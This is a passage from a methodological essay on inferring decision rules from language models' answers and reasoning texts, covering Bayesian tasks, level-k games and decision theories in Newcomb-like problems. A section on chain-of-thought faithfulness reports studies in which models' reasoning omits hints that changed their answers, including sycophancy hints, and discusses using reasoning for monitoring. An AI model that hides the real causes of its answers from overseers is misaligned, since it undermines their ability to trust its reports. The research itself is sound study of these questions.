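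where P_k and Q_k are the probabilities of that answer and that label in class k. This form assumes that the answer and the label are independent within a class.

In the earlier 70/30 mixture with 10 percent errors, a call that answers B has a 21 percent probability of having used resemblance. If the label is also wrong 10 percent of the time, a label of "Bayes' rule" lowers that probability to 3 percent, and a label of "resemblance" raises it to 70 percent. In the second case, the answer and the label are equally strong evidence for different rules, so they cancel out and leave resemblance's 70 percent share of the mixture.

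Labels can also distinguish this mixture from a single resemblance rule with a 34 percent error rate, which the answers to separate calls cannot do. The table shows how often the label would be "resemblance" in each case.

| | Among answers of A | Among answers of B |
|---|---|---|
| 70/30 mixture, 10% errors | 86% | 26% |
| One rule (resemblance), 34% errors | 90% | 90% |

If the model uses a single rule, its B answers are slips unrelated to the reasoning text, so the text's labels have the same distribution for both answers. Each call provides two indicators of the class, the answer and the label. If the label is wrong equally often in both classes, the data determine the class share and the error rates of the answer and the label, except when the classes are equally large. If the label's error rate differs between classes, there is one unknown too many, and the researcher needs another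 indicator, such as a second question put to a continuation of the same text.

### What people looked up

In *Cognition and Behavior in Normal-Form Games*, Costa-Gomes, Crawford and Broseta (2001) recorded which payoffs people looked at before choosing. The discussion-paper version (2000) describes 18 two-player games played on a computer that hid the payoffs. Subjects could look up their own and their partner's payoffs one at a time, as often as they liked, and got no feedback between games.

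The researchers fitted a mixture of nine decision rules. In their model, a subject's rule determines the lookups, with some error, and the rule and lookups together then determine the choice, again with error. Each rule's term therefore contains P(lookups | rule) × P(choice | rule, lookups), which does not require lookups and choices to be independent given the rule.

Adding the lookups changed the estimated shares. Three groups were largest when the researchers used only the choices:

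- L2, the level-2 rule.
- D1, which eliminates options that are always worse than another and treats the partner's remaining options as equally likely.
- A combined group of Naïve subjects, who play the level-1 rule, and Optimistic subjects, who aim for the highest possible payoff. The games could not separate these two rules by choices alone.

With the lookups included, Naïve and L2 each accounted for nearly half of the subjects. D1 and L2 often prescribe the same choice but require very different lookups, and the subjects' lookups fit L2 better. Costa-Gomes and colleagues put Naïve and L2 together at 65 to 90 percent of subjects and D1 at 0 to 20 percent, depending on how much confidence one has in the model of how people search.

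Lookups can rule out that a subject used a payoff, because a subject must see a payoff to use it. Reasoning text lacks this advantage because a language model receives the whole problem in its prompt. The starting odds can therefore affect the model's answer even if its text never mentions them.

### Errors in ChatGPT's written answers

In *Who is More Bayesian*, a GPT model graded 500 randomly selected written answers to the cage task from each of three ChatGPT versions. It checked each answer for nine possible errors. Three were misreadings of the problem, which occurred in at most 0.4 percent of answers. The table gives the other six, followed by the share of final choices that differed from Bayes' rule.

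| | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignored the starting odds | 82.4% | 1.4% | 0.6% |
| Ignored the sample | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Wrong starting probability | 83.4% | 2.2% | 0.6% |
| Wrong likelihood of the sample | 70.0% | 67.8% | 13.6% |
| Wrong posterior probability or odds | 98.4% | 72.0% | 21.8% |
| Final choice contradicted the reasoning | 4.4% | 3.0% | 4.6% |
| Final choice differed from Bayes' rule | 35.2% | 14.2% | 9.2% |

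GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 both usually got the posterior wrong, but for different reasons. Most of GPT-3.5's answers left out the starting odds, so they followed a rule other than Bayes' rule, often comparing the sample with the contents of each cage. GPT-4 almost always took the starting odds into account and then miscalculated, so most of its errors were failed attempts at Bayes' rule. A calculator should therefore help GPT-4 a lot and GPT-3.5 much less.

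GPT-4's miscalculations had little effect on its choices, because a wrong posterior still leads to the right cage if it falls on the correct side of one half. From its choices alone, GPT-4 would look like a fairly reliable Bayesian, even though its posterior was wrong in 72 percent of answers.

An answer that ignores the starting odds also counts as having the wrong starting probability and the wrong posterior, so GPT-3.5's high rates for those two errors mostly count the same answers as the first row. But GPT-3.5 was also bad at the calculation, since at least nine in ten of the 17.6 percent of its answers that used the starting odds had the wrong posterior.

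A human grader checked samples of 50 answers and found that the final choice contradicted the reasoning in 2 percent of GPT-4's answers and 14 percent of GPT-4o's. The latter figure is three times the automatic grader's 4.6 percent. If 4.6 percent were correct, the chance of seven or more contradictions in 50 answers would be less than 1 percent, so the automatic grader probably missed some. GPT-4o's contradictions seem to have come mainly from fractions. Of the 17 sampled answers in which it left the posterior as a fraction, seven ended in the wrong choice. In one, it calculated the probability of cage A as 2612736/4200459, which is about 0.62, and then chose cage B.

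### Depth in the text and depth of the choice

Zhang and Sarkar similarly compared the depth of reasoning shown in the text with the depth of the choice in their level-k games. Their grader, Claude Opus 4.8, extracted the opponent's predicted number from each reasoning text. The depth shown in the text is one more than that number's level, and the depth of the choice is the level of the number the model submitted. The grader saw the rules and the text, but not the submitted choice or the description of the opponent, and had to support every value with an exact quotation.

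When the prompt described the opponent, the two depths were almost identical at every level from 1 to 10, even where Sonnet 4.6 fell one level short. When the models had to infer the opponent's level from past choices, the two depths matched at every level except 1 and 10 for the least noisy histories, and at no level for the noisier ones.

The models' choices at level 10 may be consistent with their reasoning. In the modified 11–20 game, the models correctly predicted that a level-9 opponent usually chooses 52, for which the scored answer is 50, but in 64 of 80 trials they chose 70, the level-0 number. Under the formula that generated these histories, the opponent chooses 52 only about 76 percent of the time, so choosing 50 earns about 68 on average, while choosing 70 always earns 70. A model that accounted for this noise would have good reason to choose 70, but the coding records this as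 level-10 reasoning followed by a level-0 choice.

Zhang and Sarkar call the agreement between text and choice an upper estimate because they could compare only trials where both depths were clear. Confused texts are harder to grade and more likely to end in a wrong choice, so the comparison leaves out more of them. They claim that the text and the choice are consistent, but not that the text caused the choice.

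### Causes that the text leaves out

A model's reasoning text can be consistent with its answer and still omit what produced that answer. Researchers test for this by adding a hint to a question and checking whether the model mentions it. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) gave 12 open-weight reasoning models 498 multiple-choice questions with six types of hint, for a total of 41,832 runs including those without hints. The hints influenced the answer in 10,276 cases. Depending on the model, the reasoning acknowledged the hint in 39.7 to 89.9 percent of these cases. In an earlier experiment with the same types of hint, Chen and colleagues (2025) found rates of 25 percent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39 percent for DeepSeek-R1.

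The order of the options could be a hidden cause of the same kind. If Gemma 4's text had given some other principle as the reason for choosing the first-listed option in Foster's experiment, a grader would have labeled those answers with a rule that did not determine them.

How often a model mentions a cause of its answer also depends on the cause. Young cites an experiment by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6 percent of harmful hints but fewer than 2 percent of helpful ones. Reasoning text might similarly reveal some decision rules much more reliably than others.

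The results also depend on which text is graded and which grader is used. In Young's keyword analysis, acknowledgments appeared in about 87.5 percent of the reasoning texts but only 28.6 percent of the final replies, so a researcher without access to the reasoning would miss most of them. Three methods of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave overall rates that differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. For sycophancy hints, which test whether a model goes along with a suggested answer, agreement between methods was sometimes barely better than chance.

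Reasoning that leaves out a hint may still be accurate in what it does say. For example, a hint might lead a model to look for an argument for option C, and that argument might then lead it to answer C. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. In its experiments, small models are told that a Stanford professor favors a randomly selected answer different from the model's original one, and the analysis looks at cases where the model switches to that answer. The paper also warns that a model may mention a hint while checking its answer even if the hint had no influence.

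Changing the text tests its influence more directly. Lanham and colleagues shortened, paraphrased and inserted mistakes into Claude models' reasoning, and found that the reasoning's effect on the answer varied substantially by task. In the cage example, a researcher could change the calculated probability for cage A from 41 to 59 percent and see whether the answer changes from B to A. If it does, the answer depends on the written result. This still would not explain why the model calculated a posterior at all.

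### Using labels that are sometimes wrong

Reasoning text only has to predict what the model will choose to help classify a call. Young cites an argument by Baker and colleagues that reasoning text can be useful for monitoring even when it is not a faithful account. Zhang and Sarkar's results give this some support. When models had to infer the opponent's level, they were more accurate if their text described the opponent as thinking about the model's own choice. Sonnet 4.6 was accurate 40 percent of the time with such a description and 19 percent without one, and Gemma 4 was accurate 21 percent of the time with one and 16 percent without. However, these descriptions may have been more common in the easier games, which could explain the higher accuracy.

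That comparison also relates each text to the choice that immediately followed it. A stronger test would use the text to predict answers to held-out items. In the shared-opening design, a grader would label each opening, and the model would then answer new cage problems in separate continuations. In the running example, if the opening determines which rule the model uses, the model would answer B to the question with four Ns in 74 percent of continuations after an opening labeled "Bayes' rule" and in 14 percent after one labeled "resemblance." If the labels had no predictive value, both figures would be 34 percent. Accurate predictions would not show that the text was a faithful account, because the model might be continuing the approach it already wrote down.

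Even if the text predicts well, the mixture model should treat the label as a fallible indicator of the true class, with a separate error rate for each class. In the running example, taking the labels as true would put the share of resemblance at 66 percent instead of 70, and the error rate for answers at 18 percent instead of 10, because a mislabeled text can make a correct application of a rule look like an error.

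Uneven labeling errors can distort the estimate much more. Suppose that in half of the resemblance calls the model writes out Bayes' formula but still answers by resemblance, and the grader labels all of these "Bayes' rule." If every other label is correct, the estimated share of resemblance falls from 70 to 35 percent. The calls labeled "Bayes' rule" would then answer A 53 percent of the time, so the researcher could at least tell that something was wrong.

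The grader should not see the final answer, because it may infer the rule from the answer's letter, and its label would then add little information beyond the answer. Unclear reasoning texts should get a separate label, with its own probability in each class, because excluding them would remove many of the calls most likely to contain errors.

To estimate how often the reasoning text is misleading, the researcher needs some calls in which the rule is known, because comparing two graders only measures how often they read the same text differently. Costa-Gomes and colleagues describe a similar test with people, in which researchers trained a control group in a bargaining experiment to reason backward from the last round. The participants weren't told how to search for information, but they came to look it up in the same backward order. With a language model, the researcher could prescribe a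 rule in the prompt and count how often the grader identifies it from the text. This would probably underestimate the error rate for ordinary calls, since a model told to use a rule is more likely to name it.

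## Applying the method to Newcomb-like choices

In Newcomb's problem, a transparent box holds $1,000 and an opaque box holds either $1 million or nothing. A highly accurate predictor put the million in the opaque box only if it predicted that the player would take that box alone. The player knows the setup but not the prediction, and takes either the opaque box alone ("one-boxing") or both boxes ("two-boxing").

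According to *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (2026), the philosopher Robert Nozick, who published the problem in 1969, argued that two seemingly valid lines of reasoning apply to it. A player who takes both boxes will most likely find the opaque one empty, which favors one-boxing. But the player's choice can't change the contents, and for any given contents, two-boxing yields $1,000 more than one-boxing. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) describes this as a conflict between expected utility and dominance, the principle of choosing an option that is better whatever the facts are.

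### Three theories as candidate rules

Philosophers have developed general theories of choice that resolve the conflict differently. Each implies an answer to every such problem, so it can serve as a decision rule in a mixture model.

- Causal decision theory (CDT) picks the option with the best effects. The choice has no effect on the contents of the boxes, so CDT takes both.
- Evidential decision theory (EDT) picks the option with the highest expected payoff given that the player chooses it. If the predictor is right 99 percent of the time, one-boxing is worth $990,000 and two-boxing $11,000. EDT one-boxes whenever the predictor's accuracy exceeds 50.05 percent.
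- Functional decision theory (FDT), which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares proposed, treats a choice as the output of a procedure that the predictor has also worked through. It picks the output that gives the best results wherever the procedure is run, so it one-boxes.

Two other problems separate EDT from FDT. In the first, both boxes are transparent and the player sees that both are full. A player following EDT takes both, because they already know the million is there. A player following FDT still takes only the box with the million, because a player whose procedure takes both would rarely have seen the million there.

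The other is the smoking lesion, in which smoking is harmless but a lesion causes both cancer and a tendency to smoke. CDT and FDT recommend smoking to anyone who enjoys it. EDT, on the usual account, recommends abstaining, because smoking would be evidence of having the lesion. The table gives the usual predictions, where 1 means the theory recommends the choice named on the left. The last column assumes that 30 percent of subjects follow CDT, 50 percent EDT and 20 percent FDT, all without errors.

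| Choice | Causal | Evidential | Functional | Rate in the mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-boxing in Newcomb's problem | 0 | 1 | 1 | 70% |
| One-boxing when both boxes are visibly full | 0 | 0 | 1 | 20% |
| Abstaining in the smoking lesion | 0 | 1 | 0 | 50% |

The evidential prediction for the smoking lesion is disputed. According to the "tickle defense," the lesion leads to smoking through an urge that the player can notice. Once the player knows about the urge, smoking gives no further evidence about the lesion, so EDT recommends smoking, as CDT does.

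### What linked answers would show

A single noisy rule can produce the same three rates as the mixture. A model that uses only EDT, but errs in applying it on 30 percent of calls in Newcomb's problem, 20 percent with the full boxes and 50 percent in the smoking lesion, also gives 70, 20 and 50 percent. We can't distinguish the two explanations from separate calls.

If each subject answers all three problems and stays in one class, the mixture also predicts the covariance between each pair of choices. This is the proportion of subjects who make both choices, minus the proportion expected if the choices were independent.

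| Pair of choices | Make both | Expected if independent | Covariance |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-boxing in Newcomb's problem and with full boxes | 20% | 14% | 0.06 |
| One-boxing in Newcomb's problem and abstaining | 50% | 35% | 0.15 |
| One-boxing with full boxes and abstaining | 0% | 10% | −0.10 |

A single rule with independent errors predicts that all three covariances are zero. Under the mixture, the same error rate e throughout would multiply the covariances by (1 − 2e)², so a 10 percent error rate would shrink them by about a third. About 300 subjects would then be enough to distinguish even the smallest covariance from zero fairly reliably.

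The negative covariance is the most informative of the three. Subjects might differ in a general taste for the modest option, such as leaving money behind or giving up cigarettes, which would make all three covariances positive. One would expect a negative value for the last pair if some subjects follow EDT and others follow FDT.

Linked answers also remove the need to assume the same error rate for every problem. Three yes/no choices give seven free proportions. A model with the three theories and a separate error rate for each problem has five parameters, which leaves two degrees of freedom to test its fit. The parameters are identifiable if each theory accounts for some of the samples and every error rate is below one half.

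### Why three answer rates are not enough

A researcher who has only separate calls might assume that one error rate applies to all three problems. Let N be the rate of one-boxing in Newcomb's problem, F the rate of one-boxing with full boxes, and S the rate of abstaining in the smoking lesion. Without errors, N would equal F + S, because the subjects who one-box in Newcomb's problem are the FDT class and the EDT class together. With errors, the difference between the two sides gives the error rate:

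e = F + S − N.

The functional share is then (F − e)/(1 − 2e), the evidential share is (S − e)/(1 − 2e), and the remainder is causal. For example, an error rate of 10 percent would change the mixture's rates to 66, 26 and 50 percent. The formula for e gives 0.26 + 0.50 − 0.66 = 0.10, and the equations above then give the correct shares of 70 percent functional, 20 percent evidential and 10 percent causal.

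The three rates determine the three unknowns exactly, so they can't test the statistical model unless the solution is impossible, such as a negative error rate. When the rates are 70, 20 and 50 percent, the formula attributes the answers to three theories and no errors, even if they came from a language model that always follows EDT but makes different numbers of errors on different problems. The estimate of e is also imprecise, with a standard error of about 8 percentage points at 100 calls per problem.

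A fourth problem, "XOR blackmail," would make a test possible. A reliable predictor knows whether a player's house has termites, which would cost $1 million to deal with. The predictor sends a letter asking for $1,000 only if either the house has termites or the player will pay, but not both. EDT recommends paying, because payment would be evidence that there are no termites. CDT and FDT recommend refusing, because paying doesn't affect whether the house has termites.

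These predictions (0, 1, 0) match those for abstaining in the smoking lesion, so the common-error model implies that subjects make the two choices equally often. If subjects pay in 50 percent of calls but abstain in only 10 percent, the common-error model is wrong. The tickle defense would be an obvious explanation, since it removes the reason to abstain but not the reason to pay.

XOR blackmail gives little information about errors on the other two problems. Even if every subject who one-boxes with full boxes does so by mistake, comparing paying with abstaining won't reveal it. It would be useful to add a version of Newcomb's problem in which the "predictor" tosses a coin to decide whether to fill the opaque box. Taking both boxes is correct under all three theories in that version, so the rate of one-boxing measures the error rate directly and should equal F + S − N.

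#### When EDT depends on self-knowledge

Another natural addition is a prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy, where the usual predictions match those for Newcomb's problem. But a model and its copy can give different answers when both are sampled, which affects what EDT recommends. *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL*, a post on the forum LessWrong, analyzes a game in which each player earns 1 point if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 2 points and the cooperator loses 1.

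A model that is sure its copy will make the same choice should cooperate, but a model that already knows its own probability of cooperating learns nothing about the copy from its own choice, so it should defect. An intermediate case is a model that considers every probability of cooperating from 0 to 1 equally likely. It should expect the copy to cooperate with probability 2/3 if it cooperates itself and 1/3 if it defects. Its expected payoff is then 1/3 of a point for cooperating and 2/3 for defecting, so EDT recommends defecting.

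With the usual amounts in Newcomb's problem, the same probabilities give an expected payoff of about $667,000 for one-boxing and $334,000 for two-boxing. A researcher who wants a clear prediction from EDT should therefore use problems with a large prize for matching.

### A question set for Newcomb-like problems

In 2024, Caspar Oesterheld and co-authors released a set of multiple-choice questions about Newcomb-like problems. The current version, DTBench, has 537 questions, according to Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress. Of these, 407 test capability and have a correct answer. The other 130 are about attitudes, such as whether the model recommends one-boxing.

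*Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (Kundu, Tewolde et al., 2026) reproduces several of the questions. One capability question asks whether Alice, who is about to face the transparent version of Newcomb's problem, should wear a sleep mask. A mask would help someone who follows EDT, because without seeing the million they would have no reason to take both boxes. One attitude question asks whether to cooperate with an exact copy that doesn't observe the first player's choice.

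The best models now make few mistakes on the capability questions. In *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index*, Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2026) report that Claude Fable 5 scores 98 percent, compared with 40 percent for random guessing. On the attitude questions, more capable models tend to favor EDT over CDT. Kundu and colleagues credit Oesterheld and co-authors with first establishing this trend, and quote the same finding from Anthropic's evaluation of Claude Opus 4.7.

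We can't work out the class shares from an overall percentage of EDT answers, because EDT and FDT often recommend the same thing. In a comment on the post *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, Cooper, who checked all the capability questions, judged that EDT and FDT give the same answer to 13 of the 17 attitude questions on which Opus 4.7 did not fully agree with EDT, and that only two of the 17 clearly separate FDT from the standard form of EDT. In the running example, a question like Newcomb's problem would give an "EDT score" of 70 percent, of which 20 points would come from the functional class.

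Some of the other attitude questions measure more than a preference between theories, and Cooper excluded 16 such "confounded" questions from the count. One asks whether an AI assistant must warn a programmer that her training method will make an AI agent act more in line with CDT. Opus 4.7 answered "No" all four times, which counts as the CDT answer, but a model that favors EDT could easily give the same answer. A mixture model should leave out such questions, because none of the three theories prescribes an answer to them.

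The dispute over the smoking lesion also affects the scoring. One of the 13 questions resembles a version of the lesion problem in which, given the tickle defense, both EDT and FDT recommend the equivalent of smoking. Opus 4.7 chose the equivalent of abstaining, so its answer counted against EDT. Under the usual predictions in the table above, abstaining would count in favor of EDT.

The informal check *Every major LLM is a 1-box smoking thirder* reports that every model asked one-boxed in Newcomb's problem and smoked in the smoking lesion. These answers fit FDT, but they also fit EDT with the tickle defense. Asking about the version of Newcomb's problem with visibly full boxes would distinguish the two. The post describes the check as an exploration that would ideally be repeated thousands of times per model.

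### Cooperation with a similar player

Kundu and colleagues tested whether nine language models cooperate more with players who resemble them. In their prisoner's dilemma, each player earns 2 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 3 and the other player earns nothing. They told each model that the other player's decision-making was a given percentage similar to its own, from 0 to 100 in steps of 10. Each model answered ten times at each level.

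CDT recommends defecting at every level of similarity. EDT's recommendation depends on what "similar" means. Suppose that, at similarity s, the other player makes the same choice for the same reason with probability s and otherwise defects. Cooperating then earns 2s on average and defecting earns 1, so EDT cooperates when s is above 50 percent. FDT would usually agree if the similarity reflects a shared way of deciding, so this game can distinguish CDT from the other two theories but not EDT from FDT.

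| Model | Cooperation as stated similarity rises |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Gemma 4 31B, Qwen 3.5 27B | Rises from 0% to 100%, becoming complete at a similarity of 60–80% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | None at any level |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Peaks at 70% when similarity is 80%, then falls to 0% |
| GPT-4o | Mixed at every level, rising slowly |

A gradual rise could come from one evidential rule that is noisy near the 50 percent threshold, or from a mixture of causal and evidential calls. The results at 100 percent similarity help distinguish these explanations. A constant share of causal calls would keep cooperation below 100 percent there, but the six models in the top row cooperated fully. With only ten answers, full cooperation is compatible with a causal share of up to about 26 percent.

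Kundu and colleagues also tested the models with different payoffs. Raising the benefit of the other player's cooperation by 3 or 7 points lowered the evidential threshold from 50 percent to 20 or 10 percent. Gemini, DeepSeek and Gemma then cooperated almost every time once similarity reached 10 to 30 percent, while GPT-5.4 mini still always defected. Multiplying all the payoffs by 3 or 10, which leaves the threshold unchanged, had no qualitative effect.

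Claude Haiku's cooperation fell at the highest similarity levels, which doesn't fit a mixture with constant shares. As similarity rises, evidential calls should become more likely to cooperate and causal calls should keep defecting, so total cooperation should never fall. Either the causal share grew at the highest levels or Claude used a rule outside the list. When the prompt attributed the similarity score to a named test, Claude's cooperation rose steadily with similarity.

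#### Different reasoning from the same prompt

Kundu and colleagues reproduce reasoning texts in which a model uses both theories across its answers to the same prompt. At 60 percent similarity, Gemma defects in one reply because defection is the dominant strategy, and in another it calculates an expected payoff and cooperates. Two replies from Claude Haiku at 80 percent similarity differ in the same way. The texts are selected examples, so they do not show how common each type of reasoning is.

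Different answers can also come from the same rule. In two replies at 50 percent similarity, Kimi calculates that cooperating and defecting have equal expected payoffs. It cooperates in one because the similarity makes mutual cooperation attainable, and defects in the other because defection is safer if the similarity estimate is slightly off. A mixture model should not treat these replies as two theories, and a design with fewer near-ties would avoid the ambiguity.

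#### Cooperation without evidence

Some of the cooperation may be a response to the word "similar" rather than a result of evidential reasoning. In a control condition, the similarity score came from comparing sequences of coin tosses or die rolls that an external process had generated for each player. Such a score is no evidence of how the other player will choose, so all three theories recommend defecting. Only DeepSeek and Gemma identified the score as random noise, and they still cooperated about 25 and 67 percent of the time, respectively, when the score was 100 percent.

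This control is also evidence against assuming the same error rate in every condition. When the prompt didn't mention similarity, every model except GPT-4o defected almost every time. If cooperating on the basis of coin tosses is an error, the error rate is close to zero in one condition and 67 percent in another. A better statistical model might include a fourth class that cooperates whenever the stated similarity is high, whatever its source.

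Kundu and colleagues also used the Newcomb-like question set to measure similarity, by counting how often two models gave the same answer. The set includes capability questions, on which two models can agree just because both know the correct answer. A similarity score for predicting choices would be more informative if it used only attitude questions on which the theories disagree.

### Stated theories as predictors of class

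A researcher can ask subjects which decision theory they favor and use the answer as a covariate of class membership, like the wording of the prompt in the earlier example. With three classes, the model has two equations:

log(λ_E/λ_C) = a_E + b_E w  
log(λ_F/λ_C) = a_F + b_F w

Here λ_C, λ_E and λ_F are the causal, evidential and functional shares, and w is 1 if the subject names FDT and 0 otherwise. A large positive b_F would mean that subjects who name FDT are much more likely to choose what FDT prescribes than what CDT prescribes.

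Suppose 60 of 300 subjects say they use FDT. If their statements match their classes perfectly, all 60 will one-box when both boxes are visibly full. If the statements are unrelated to the classes, about 12 will one-box, the same 20 percent as in the whole group. Newcomb's problem is a weaker check on these subjects, because about 42 of the 60 would one-box even if their statements were unrelated to their classes.

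The statement and the choices should come from separate continuations of a shared opening, because a model that has just named FDT may choose whatever it associates with that name. The statements also have to vary between subjects. *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL* asked several models for their favorite theory, and Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each named FDT in all 100 replies. Under that prompt, w is always 1 for calls to either model, so it cannot predict anything. A study could still compare statements across models or personas, although a persona might supply both the theory and the choices.

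#### Training choices and measuring statements

The main experiment in *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL* changed a model's choices and then measured its statements. The researchers trained Kimi K2.6 on 32 prompts presenting prisoner's dilemmas against another instance of the same model. They scored each reply by the points its choice would earn against the other replies to the same prompt, then reinforced replies that scored above the average. A reply that defects never scores below the average for its prompt, so the training favors defection.

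In 1,000 samples, Kimi was 3.4 times as likely to name CDT as the correct decision theory after training as before. On the 130 attitude questions, 24 answers changed from agreeing only with EDT to agreeing only with CDT, and two changed the other way. Three of those 24 questions were abstract, and the rest concerned specific situations, such as those involving predictors or games with several players. The training prompts did not contain terms such as "prisoner" or "decision theory," but Kimi reliably recognized the game.

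This is evidence that one model's choices are linked to the theories it states, but not that the model uses a theory to choose. Training might instead have strengthened a general association between defection and CDT, as a reader suggested in the comments. Researchers could check this by fitting a mixture model before and after training, using answers about specific situations to estimate the classes and answers to the abstract questions as covariates.

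The attitude results rest on one sampled answer per question. For one of these questions, the post also reports about 1,000 answers from before training and 1,000 from after. The question describes a survey in which LessWrong users strongly favored one-boxing, then asks whether the model agrees more with EDT or CDT. Kimi answered "CDT" 12 percent of the time before training and 25 percent after, so a single answer could easily fail to show the change. Random variation would tend to move answers in both directions about equally, so the 24-to-2 split is good evidence of an overall shift but not of a change on any particular question.

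The wording of a question also affects which theory a model states. After training, Kimi agreed in 18 of 20 replies that cooperating with a twin was irrational. It never agreed that LessWrong recommends irrational behavior in the same game, because it tended to conclude in its reasoning that cooperation was rational. If a stated theory varies this much with the question, using one statement will make the link between stated theory and the classes look weaker than it is. Several differently worded questions would measure the attitude better.

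#### Interpreting disagreement

Suppose a model names FDT but takes both boxes when both are visibly full. It may be wrong about what FDT recommends, or it may be using another rule. To distinguish these explanations, the researcher can ask a capability question about what FDT would do, in a separate continuation of the same opening. If the model answers "take both," its choice is consistent with its mistaken version of FDT, whereas "take only one" shows that it can identify the recommendation but did not follow it. Fable 5 scored 98 percent on the capability questions, so errors about FDT are less likely to explain a mismatch in the strongest models.

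A model's choices may match the theory it names because published discussions of Newcomb's problem pair each theory with its recommended choice. The model could reproduce both without applying the theory. A better test uses unfamiliar stories with the same structure and no philosophical vocabulary. If models that name FDT also make the choices FDT prescribes in those stories, then naming FDT predicts the use of a rule that carries over to new problems.
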